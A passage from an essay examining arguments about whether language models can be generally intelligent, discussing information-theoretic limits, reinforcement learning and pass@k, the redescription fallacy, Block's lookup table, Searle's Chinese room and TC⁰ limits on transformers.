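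Deutsch also objects that a simulation of human evolution, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral experiment in history because the creatures in it would suffer. That is a reason not to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the experiment any less likely to succeed.

The lack of a theory does not rule out that training has produced general intelligence without understanding, but none of this shows that it has. Deutsch himself says, in the interview with Naval, that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of it. He was rejecting a proof that somebody had attributed to him, but the remark also applies to a proof that a particular system cannot be generally intelligent.

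### Whether more can come out than went in

Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence included programs that learned to play games. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a rebuttal in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.

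Samuel wrote the most famous of the programs that learned games. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. He saw no contradiction between this result and the objection, and there is none if he meant only that the program's goals came from him. He gave it the goal of winning, and it never acquired another. But if the objection also covers skill, his own program is a counterexample, because he could not have put in skill that he didn't have.

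Like Lovelace, Samuel had a stronger case about where a machine's purposes come from than about what it can find out. Defenders of his slogan can still cite precise mathematical results from information theory that resemble it.

The best known is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, which is written X→Y→Z. Then

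I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A detective who has only the report can think about it for a year, but her conclusion will carry no more information about the toss than the report does.

This does limit language models. If nobody recorded what a medieval farmer ate on a certain morning, and no other trace of it reached the training data, no amount of training will recover it. In the conversation that Walker hosted, Pinker makes the related point that no intelligence could deduce from first principles whether a drug works. Somebody has to run the trial and wait for the results.

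A second result concerns Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If a computer applies a procedure f to x, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. A person could print f(x) by running the program for x and then the procedure, so the output can never be much more complex than the input and the procedure together. By this measure, a table of the first billion digits of π contains hardly more than the short program that calculates them.

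### Why these results do not limit usable knowledge

In Shannon's sense, the prime factors of 8,051 contain no information beyond the number itself, because once the number is fixed there is no uncertainty about its factors. They also add very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can find the factors of any number. But most people who look at 8,051 don't know that it is 83 × 97. Someone who tried dividing it by each prime in order would find out on the 23rd division.

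The same gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and a message that anyone who knew the number's two prime factors could decode. Every reader had all the information needed to find those factors, but dividing by the primes in order would have taken more than 10^61 divisions. Even with far better methods, nobody read the message until 1994, when some 600 volunteers pooled their computers. By the measures used in both theorems, the volunteers added no information, or almost none, yet they learned something that only the people who set the puzzle had known.

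The theorems measure what an observer with unlimited computing time could extract, and for such an observer the axioms of arithmetic already contain every theorem. People and computers have limited time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu, Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argue that by such a measure deterministic processing can create information. The older theorems remain true, and most computation is still worthless, but these theorems don't imply that a program never produces knowledge its makers lacked.

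Deutsch gives a different argument for confinement in Naval, in *The Deutsch Files I*. He says that anyone who defines creativity can build a formal system around the definition, and that a system confined in this way could never produce anything outside it. For example, he says a machine that knew only the standard axioms of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, because proving it involves stepping outside the system. If the axioms are consistent, there are truths of arithmetic they cannot prove, but Gödel's theorem in its usual conditional form can be encoded as a statement of arithmetic and derived from them. That form says that if the axioms are consistent, they leave a certain sentence unproved. Nothing in the axioms marks this theorem, among infinitely many, as the one worth deriving. Deutsch may well be right that finding it is the hard part, but a system confined to the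 axioms could still derive it.

The no-free-lunch theorems look like a more direct threat to general intelligence. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, roughly, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. Suppose a program has seen the binary sequence 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next digit. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no method can predict it better than a coin toss.

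The theorems depend on the assumption that every sequence is equally likely. In such a world, the past would be no guide to the future, and no animal could learn anything either. If the theorems ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in people. They do show that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. One LessWrong commenter sensibly concludes that a learner can escape the theorems by drawing on experience of many related problems. Human text contains a great deal of such experience.

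### What training actually supplies

The objection sounds much less compelling once one lists what goes into a language model. The largest input is human text, which records what billions of people found out over several thousand years, often with great difficulty. Another is computation, which can turn information that is present but unusable into something a model can act on, as it did with the 129-digit number. Further training adds judgments from human and automatic checkers. Finally, a model gets information from the world whenever it runs a search, an experiment or a program that interacts with something outside.

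These inputs contribute in different ways. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, each verdict of right or wrong carries at most about 0.81 bits on average, so reinforcement learning supplies very little information per attempt compared with the amount of text the model generates. When the checker is a program that verifies mathematics, logic already determines its verdicts, so they add computation. An experiment's result, however, may not follow from anything in the training text. Once that result reaches the model, the chain X→Y→Z no longer describes the situation, because the model now has information about the world that didn't come through the text.

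Some sceptics think these inputs are not enough to produce abilities that none of them contained. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* argues that human intelligence does more than mechanically recombine what came before. It quotes a recent textbook on evolving neural networks for the claim that neural networks interpolate well within their training data but extrapolate poorly beyond it.

When Naval asks Deutsch about the idea that creativity is just mixing things together, Deutsch replies that only the word "just" is false. Every skyscraper is an arrangement of atoms, and its architect drew on earlier ideas, but our ancestors who banged rocks together did not already have the skyscraper. Similarly, he says, the pterodactyl's ability to fly did not exist in its ancestors or in the first cells, or anywhere else, until it evolved. Evolution consists of variation and selection, and selection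 makes it more than mere recombination. This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether anything selects among a language model's recombinations, and how well, than to ask whether the model recombines.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic case of selection without human examples. David Silver, Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. The program started with the rules of the game and a network with random weights. Given a position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network did alone. The program played against itself using this search, then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games.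 Improving the network also improved the search, which then produced better examples for the next round of training.

After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played a thousand games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined for years. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind had used about 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, so AlphaZero's skill was not something for nothing, but no one had given it any chess knowledge beyond the rules. By Kolmogorov's measure, that skill adds almost nothing to the rules of chess, the training program and any random numbers used, which is a good reason not to use that measure for skill.

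Deutsch argued that if a program makes a fortune by finding complicated trades, the value comes from the inventor's idea of how to look for them. Patel replied, citing AlphaZero, that a blank network might work out the trades for itself. Deutsch allowed that this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone. He thereby gives up the general claim that no more comes out of a program than went into it, and keeps a narrower one about problems where nobody can state in advance what counts as winning.

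Chess also provides an example closer to a language model. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu, Naomi Saphra and colleagues trained transformers to predict the moves in records of human games, without self-play or any reward for winning. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000 on an online chess site, and it reached a rating of about 1500. A model limited to players rated up to 1300 also surpassed the players it learned from, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not.

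The model can outplay the weak players it learned from because they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 60% of them find the best move, and the other 40% are spread evenly over four bad ones. A model that predicts these players accurately gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each bad one 0.1. If it chooses moves in proportion to their probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the players do. If it always chooses the likeliest move, it plays the best one every time. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature, and the low settings produced the high ratings. The method cannot correct a mistake that most players share, which may be why it failed with the more uniform games of the stronger players. This is a modest way to surpass the people a model imitates, but it refutes the idea that an imitator can never be better than the best of them.

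### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers who study reinforcement learning in language models disagree about the same question. They dispute whether this training teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

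pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. The measure therefore separates reliability from range. Consider two invented models on a set of ten problems:

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% on all ten problems | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% on seven problems, 0% on three | 63% | 70% |

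The second model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first try, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen, Rui Lu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made the models better at finding solutions already within the base model's range, and narrowed that range somewhat. Learning from a stronger model's output, by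 contrast, could extend that range.

When k is high, a model may reach a right answer by luck. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems, and found that most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

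Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao, Ximing Lu and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Nvidia, replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Its average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on the logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. Training widened the model's range most where it had been weak, but sometimes narrowed it where the model was already strong, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

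These results are compatible. Short training on familiar problems may mostly make a model better at what it can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar ones extends what it can do. The Nvidia model was small, though, and had already learned from a much stronger model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much reinforcement learning alone could improve a model.

Sharpening can add an ability that a model lacked in practice. A language model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any base model could in principle produce any text, including a proof of every provable theorem. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. Its chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10^301. If training raises each probability to 0.999, the chance becomes 37%. This could be called sharpening, because the model could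 already produce the proof in principle, but before training it would never have done so in practice.

In Naval's first interview with him, Deutsch recalls a thermodynamics textbook with a footnote about the monkeys who are supposed to type the works of Shakespeare eventually. The textbook's author wrote that they never would, because in physics "never" is the right word for an event so improbable. Deutsch adds that *On the Origin of Species* exists somewhere in the space of all hundred-page books, but that Darwin didn't find it by searching that space. He meant that chatbots lack whatever Darwin had. But the same reasoning counts against the claim that training gives a model nothing new whenever the right answer was already among its possible outputs. Nearly everything is among those outputs, and what the model can do depends on which of them it can find.

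## Inferring what a system lacks from a description of its parts

Some sceptics think a description of how a language model works already shows what it lacks, so nothing it produced would change their minds. They say it is only matrix multiplication, or only predicts the next token, and conclude that it cannot understand or reason. The inference appears in academic work too. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, warns psychologists against replacing human subjects with language models, and writes that the models "have no minds" but are statistical models that manipulate language. Lin gives other reasons, such as the models' lack of sensory experience, but in that sentence Lin treats being a statistical model as incompatible with having a mind.

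### Matrices and ions

According to Millière and Buckner, critics commit the redescription fallacy when they argue that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be explained "in less abstract and more deflationary ...", such as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. Millière and Buckner compare this to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Harmony is a relation between notes, so we shouldn't expect to find it in a single hammer. They are discussing whether networks are good models of human cognition, but people make the same mistake when they argue that a network lacks the capacity itself.

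They also mention the brain, where the parallel is easiest to see in full:

| | Language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Everything it does consists of matrix multiplications and a few other simple operations. | Everything it does consists of ions crossing membranes, molecules binding to receptors and similar events. |
| Premise | No such operation understands anything. | No such event understands anything. |
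| Conclusion | So a language model does not understand anything. | So a brain does not understand anything. |

The premises about the brain are true, as far as anyone knows, but the conclusion is false, so this form of argument is invalid.

The parallel with the brain proves only that the argument is bad. Someone could argue in the same way that a pocket calculator doesn't understand French because it is only transistors switching on and off. That argument is just as bad, but its conclusion is true. A better reason to believe the conclusion is that we know how the designers arranged the transistors, and that arrangement only does arithmetic. A language model might turn out to be like the calculator or like the brain.

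A sceptic can reply that the argument fails for brains but works for language models because brains have something matrices lack, such as a soul or some special property of living tissue. But the sceptic then has to show that understanding requires this extra thing, and the fact that the model multiplies matrices doesn't show this.

Millière and Buckner say a low-level description can support such a conclusion only with evidence that a system of that description is inherently incapable of having the capacity. They list six kinds of evidence about language models. Four (architecture, learning objective, size and training data) are available before training begins. They think these four are often insufficient because many of the disputes depend on what a model acquires during training. To learn that, researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour and its internal representations and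 computations.

Sometimes, though, the four are enough to show what a model lacks. If a model has no tools and its training text ends in 2023, we can tell without inspecting its weights that it can only guess the result of an election held in 2024.

### Whether a model is "just" a next-token predictor

Much of the dispute is about the word "just". The essay *against llm reductionism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that it is partly true to call a language model "just" an autocomplete engine. But it argues that people who say this also tend to imply that the model relies on rote memory and cannot handle anything unlike its training data. These claims may be true of a given model, but they do not follow from the fact that it predicts tokens.

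Grzankowski and colleagues, who argued that further training had changed what language models are for, also ask why anyone would stop the description at tokens. Someone more hard-nosed could say that a language model just crunches numbers and has nothing to do with words. They reply that developers adjusted the numbers to make the model better at predicting tokens, so "next-token predictor" is the more accurate description. But developers then adjusted the same numbers to make it better at answering questions, so the same reasoning leads to "question answerer". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that tokens are the natural place to stop. It wouldn't trouble a sceptic who was content with "number cruncher", but that sceptic would still have to explain why a similar description of the brain doesn't rule out intelligence in people.

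Their other argument concerns explanation. They compare two hypothetical systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone cannot explain why the first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot say how to whisk an egg. The example is weaker than it looks, because a sceptic can explain the difference by saying the systems learned to predict different text.

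Grzankowski and colleagues make a more helpful comparison with biology. On the gene's-eye view, which Richard Dawkins popularised, natural selection acts only on genes. They object that some "selfish" genetic elements spread copies of themselves while disrupting the genome they belong to. A biologist has to follow selection on both the element and the whole genome to understand what is happening. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting one token after another, but an explanation of why the paragraph makes sense has to include the relations among tokens that the model has learned. The gene's-eye view still has defenders, but the point about paragraphs doesn't depend on who is right about genes. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether these learned relations amount to a grasp of meaning, and say only that a next-token predictor could, in principle, use meaning.

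Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuses the target of training with what training produces. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but somebody solving an equation isn't thinking about either, and a monk can swear an oath of celibacy. Alexander adds that, according to an influential theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If so, people are next-sense-datum predictors in much the way that language models are next-token predictors, and they can still do mathematics.

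Predictive coding is one theory of the brain among several, but Alexander's main point doesn't depend on it, because the example of evolution is enough to show that what a process optimizes for is different from what it produces. He also makes the stronger claim that the structures training creates look like "good, normal thinking" in both humans and AIs, which the analogy can't establish. Selection for survival and reproduction also produced mushrooms and jellyfish, so a target can be compatible with thinking without guaranteeing it.

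A sceptic might object that a language model is still predicting tokens whenever it runs, whereas evolution is no longer selecting anything while a person solves an equation. This is true of the form of the model's output, but we learn little about a novel from being told that its author typed one character after another. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the sceptic to someone who thinks that a picture encoded in 1s and 0s cannot portray a red flower.

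The same page claims that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. Its example is an interview in which a physics student questions a professor, who thinks silently before answering. A network would predict the answer better if it knew some physics. But the claim is too strong, since Gómez-Rodríguez's Markov chain predicted words using only a table of counts. The example shows that the training objective can reward knowledge of physics, but it doesn't show that any particular network has acquired it.

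### Shanahan's case for remembering the mechanism

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, rejects the bad inference but still thinks it important to keep the mechanism in mind. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he says explicitly that he is not arguing that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, have beliefs or reason. He worries that we will credit these systems with human abilities out of habit, because they behave so much like people even though they work so differently.

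He says that when we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong", we have, in an important sense, asked which words are likely to come next given the statistics of human text, not who walked on the Moon. He also distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. To show the difference, he points out that a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

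This shows that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but not that a system trained to acquire one must lack the other. Shanahan argues for that separately. He thinks that belief requires the ability to correct oneself in light of evidence, and that a language model on its own has nothing outside its text to check its words against. In one passage he concludes that its internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts.

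That conclusion seems too strong. A network that works out 17 × 23 writes "391" because it follows a procedure that tracks the right answer, which does not require consulting the world. Facts about the world are harder, but a reader can still learn something about them by comparing texts. Historians of ancient Rome cannot observe the events they study, yet they can often tell which of two chroniclers is lying. Shanahan could fairly reply that historians have spent their lives among real people and places, and that a newly discovered inscription could lead them to revise their opinion.

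Shanahan also treats reasoning differently from belief. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can draw this conclusion without ever having encountered a squirgle. So a lack of contact with the world is no objection to the claim that language models reason. His concern is whether their arguments can be trusted. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by logical rules, so its steps are guaranteed to follow from one another. A language model may produce a valid argument by completing a familiar pattern, with no such guarantee. Shanahan says that to trust its arguments fully, researchers would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism faithful to logic. His advice to be cautious until then is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no such mechanism exists.

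Grzankowski and colleagues had quoted Shanahan as a leading example of the view they were attacking. Shanahan (2024) replied in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he regretted some of his wording. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now thought "cast as" would have been better. He said he was asking when a word like "belief" is appropriate, and had never meant to make metaphysical claims by using "just" or "really".

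Shanahan answers that question with a series of increasingly capable systems. The first is the bare model, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. The second is a simple chatbot. We may say that it "thinks" a colleague wrote a certain paper, but we cannot ask it to go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water. Later systems also accept images, then fetch web pages or run code, and finally control a robot or an avatar in a simulated world. At each step, he says, we need fewer caveats when we speak of belief. Many current systems search the web and run programs, so his argument against attributing beliefs to the bare model applies to them only in part.

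Shanahan's original paper also contains a thought experiment that counts against the argument from construction. Suppose an astronomical number of human raters trained a network from scratch. The network would start by producing random tokens, and the raters would reward whatever looked slightly more like sense. After an immensely long time, it might have abilities comparable to those of an ordinary language model, although nobody had trained it to predict text. Shanahan concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that produced it.

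### Block's machine with a reply for everything

Learning how a system works sometimes seems to show that it lacks intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as sensibly as a person. Its programmers have written out in advance every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After each reply, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

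Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible strings is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1,500

Block notes that the machine could save space by storing its conversations as a tree, with one reply to each thing the person might say. Only the person's 50 sentences would then vary, which reduces the number of conversations to about 10^750. That is still far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

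In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) allows longer remarks of up to 500 characters, made almost entirely from the 10,000 most common words. He finds at least 10^367 possible remarks for each turn.

| Method of counting | Possible remarks per turn | Turns that vary | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, whole conversations | 10^15 | 100 | 10^1,500 |
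| Same sentences, one stored reply to each | 10^15 | 50 | 10^750 |
| McDermott, longer remarks | 10^367 | 50 | 10^18,350 |

(McDermott himself gives the last total as about 10^17,500, but 10^367 multiplied by itself over 50 turns comes to 10^18,350.)

Block wants to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He says his machine has this capacity but "has the intelligence of a toaster". The machine is impossible in practice, but he needs only a coherent example to refute the definition.

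Most people who hear the example agree. We normally assume that a person who makes a clever pun thought of it, but when Block's machine makes one, a programmer thought of the pun, foresaw the conversation in which it would be funny, and wrote it down, and the machine only looked it up. Block gives a similar example in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. His play is brilliant, but once we learn his method we stop treating it as evidence that he is good at chess. In both cases, knowing how the performance is produced matters because it fully explains the performance and shows that somebody else did all the thinking.

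So the example gives little support to the general argument from construction. Block considers the objection that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would really belong to its programmers. He replies that if engineers gave a machine mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did much to produce it. He says the machine in his example lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

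McDermott thinks even Block's verdict on the table is too hasty. Suppose scientists write a program that really thinks like Aunt Bertha. The program can receive only a finite number of inputs in an hour, so another program could automatically convert it into a table of what it would say in every case. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the original program, and that anyone who attributes mental states to the original should also attribute them to the table.

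Programmers often replace calculations with stored results, so there is no obvious point at which a thinking program would become a mere table. But the finished table seems to lack something the program had. If a calculator prints a multiplication table and a child reads 391 from it, the calculator did the multiplication when it made the table, and the child hasn't multiplied anything. By the same reasoning, the thinking behind the converted table took place during the conversion. McDermott has shown that Block's verdict on the table is open to dispute, but it still seems more plausible than the alternative.

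A language model cannot be such a table. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has about 10^12 weights, far too few to store 10^750 replies, so it must produce most of its conversation in some other way. It could still rely heavily on memory. Millière and Buckner point out that networks can memorise the right answers to millions of items that have been labelled at random, where there is no principle to learn. They therefore suggest treating the claim that language models merely retrieve stored text as a null hypothesis, which researchers assume at the start and try to refute with evidence. Millière and Buckner themselves think the models do more than retrieve text.

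### The Chinese room

John Searle's argument is more ambitious than Block's, because it is meant to apply to every possible program. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about short stories literally understood the stories. If a man in a story storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this.

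Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He identifies the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes other symbols back. Without his knowing it, the symbols coming in are questions and those going out are answers, and the rules are so good that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument can be set out like this:

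1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument is valid, and few people dispute that Searle would not understand Chinese. The main objection, known as the systems reply, is to the first premise. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Expecting Searle himself to understand it would be like expecting a single neuron to.

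Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This makes the systems reply feel less natural, but it doesn't refute it. A computer can run a program that imitates an older computer, and the two can differ in what they store and what they can do, even though every step of the older one takes place inside the newer one. In the same way, a man who had memorised the rules might contain a process that understood Chinese without understanding it himself. This idea is strange, but so is the idea of a man memorising enough rules to converse like a native speaker. Searle thinks it absurd to believe in a second understander merely because the theory needs one. The defender of the systems reply has given no independent evidence that it exists, and so hasn't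 shown that Searle is wrong either.

According to the robot reply, a program that only exchanges symbols may not understand them, but if engineers put it in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. Searle answers that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that a program alone is not enough for understanding. He also imagines himself in a room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from a camera, and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he would still be following rules without knowing what the symbols meant. Shanahan's series of systems leads towards such a robot, and he thinks that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as the systems get closer to it. If the systems reply is right, Searle's ignorance inside the robot doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding, and its connections to the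 world may well help it understand.

Searle held that brains are machines that think, and that they understand because of their causal powers, which another kind of machine might share. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison works badly for arithmetic, because a computer that simulates adding 2 and 3 has added them. Solving problems seems much more like adding than like a rainstorm, while understanding, in Searle's sense, is harder to classify.

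Searle accepts that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker and denies only that it understands. His argument therefore doesn't count against general intelligence if that means competence across a wide range of problems, or the ability to do most jobs. A room that did an accountant's work, for example, would complete clients' tax returns correctly without understanding them. If general intelligence is defined to require understanding, the argument does apply, provided that it survives the systems reply.

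Lin uses the Chinese room to argue that language models give responses that appear intelligent but lack genuine understanding. He then says that, without lived experience, the models cannot truly replicate human common sense or mathematical reasoning. If he means that they will get certain problems wrong, the Chinese room does not support that claim, because the room answers correctly. The claim would be about performance rather than understanding, and people can test it by giving the models those problems.

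### When the inference is valid

Facts about how a system is built show that it lacks a capacity if they exclude every internal organisation that could realise the capacity. A very small network can meet this condition. Take the single unit that computes "and" or "or" depending on the number b, and let it also multiply its two inputs by weights, w₁ and w₂. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Could it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1? It would have to satisfy all of these:

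- b ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that it outputs 1 when only one input is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 1

Adding the two conditions in the middle line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, which contradicts the last line. So no choice of weights will work, and we can know this without training or inspecting any units.

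But three such units can compute "exclusive or" together. One computes "or", another computes "and", and the third outputs 1 when the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Each unit still can't compute "exclusive or" alone, so someone who examined them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network can't either.

Block's table may also meet the condition. A description of the table covers the machine's whole organisation, so if looking up a reply that somebody else prepared is not intelligence, nothing else in the machine could be. McDermott would dispute that looking up such a reply is not intelligence. Searle tries to meet the condition by arguing that no program of any kind would be enough for understanding. If his premises are true, it follows that language models don't understand, so his critics have to attack a premise.

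The descriptions "it is matrix multiplication" and "it predicts the next token" fit far too many possible networks to rule out general intelligence. Even if each weight in DeepSeek's larger model could take only two values, the architecture would allow 2^1,600,000,000,000 different settings. The training objective excludes the settings that predict text badly, but the rest could include networks that calculate, networks that remember, and possibly some that think. To rule out networks that think, a sceptic needs either a theorem that covers all the possible settings or an examination of the ones that training produced.

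A sceptic might make the weaker claim that a model's construction only makes intelligence unlikely. This is a legitimate argument, and facts about training can support it. If a model solves a problem whose solution appeared in its training text, memory is a likely explanation, and its success is weak evidence that it can reason. But facts about training are much less help in explaining its success on a problem that nobody had written down before, so the likelihood of the sceptic's conclusion depends on what the model can do with new problems.

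## What has been proved about the limits of transformers and of learning

A sceptic who wants to rule out general intelligence without inspecting a trained model needs a theorem. Researchers have proved several theorems about what transformers can compute, and some claim to have proved one about what training can produce. These theorems come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them grows with the length of the input.

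### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups n times. A model receives the list of swaps and must output the ball's final position as its next token. A program could track the ball with a loop, but a transformer has no loop within a single pass. It has the same number of layers whether the list contains ten swaps or ten million.

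Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a theorem about this restriction in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that a transformer with limited numerical precision that answers in one pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined by circuits of threshold gates, which take any number of bits and output 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, in another version, at most k). The gates are connected without loops, and the circuit's depth is the length of the longest route from an input to the output. A function is in TC⁰ if, for every input length n, there is a circuit that computes it, the depth stays constant as n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a program using very little memory can write out the circuit for any n.

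TC⁰ is larger than it may sound, since it includes multiplication and sorting. But most complexity theorists believe that the problem of the five cups lies outside it. (With four cups it lies inside, for the same algebraic reason that there is a general formula for solving quartic equations but not quintic ones.)

The theorem assumes that the number of bits in each of the transformer's internal values grows only with the logarithm of n. Real models meet this assumption because they use a fixed number of bits. A more important caveat is that the limit applies only once n is large enough, and the theorem doesn't specify how large. For the cups, it could be very large. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, which would reduce 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a network with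 60 layers could follow about a billion swaps.

Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. One is deciding whether a statement follows from a list of facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". The chain of rules may be long, and nobody knows how to shorten it in general. A limit on solving such problems in one pass would matter much more, because we expect a general intelligence to follow a long argument.

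Nobody has proved that this problem lies outside TC⁰ either. Complexity theorists think it does, but they have been unable to rule out that shallow circuits are more powerful than they expect. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves a similar question open for the problem of working through deep trees of prerequisites.

One limit does not depend on such a conjecture. The permanent of a grid of 0s and 1s can count the ways to assign n workers to n jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a strict version of TC⁰ cannot compute permanents, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that one-pass transformers can compute only what that version can. But people can't calculate large permanents either, so this limit is hardly a reason to deny that a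 system is intelligent.

### How intermediate steps change the result

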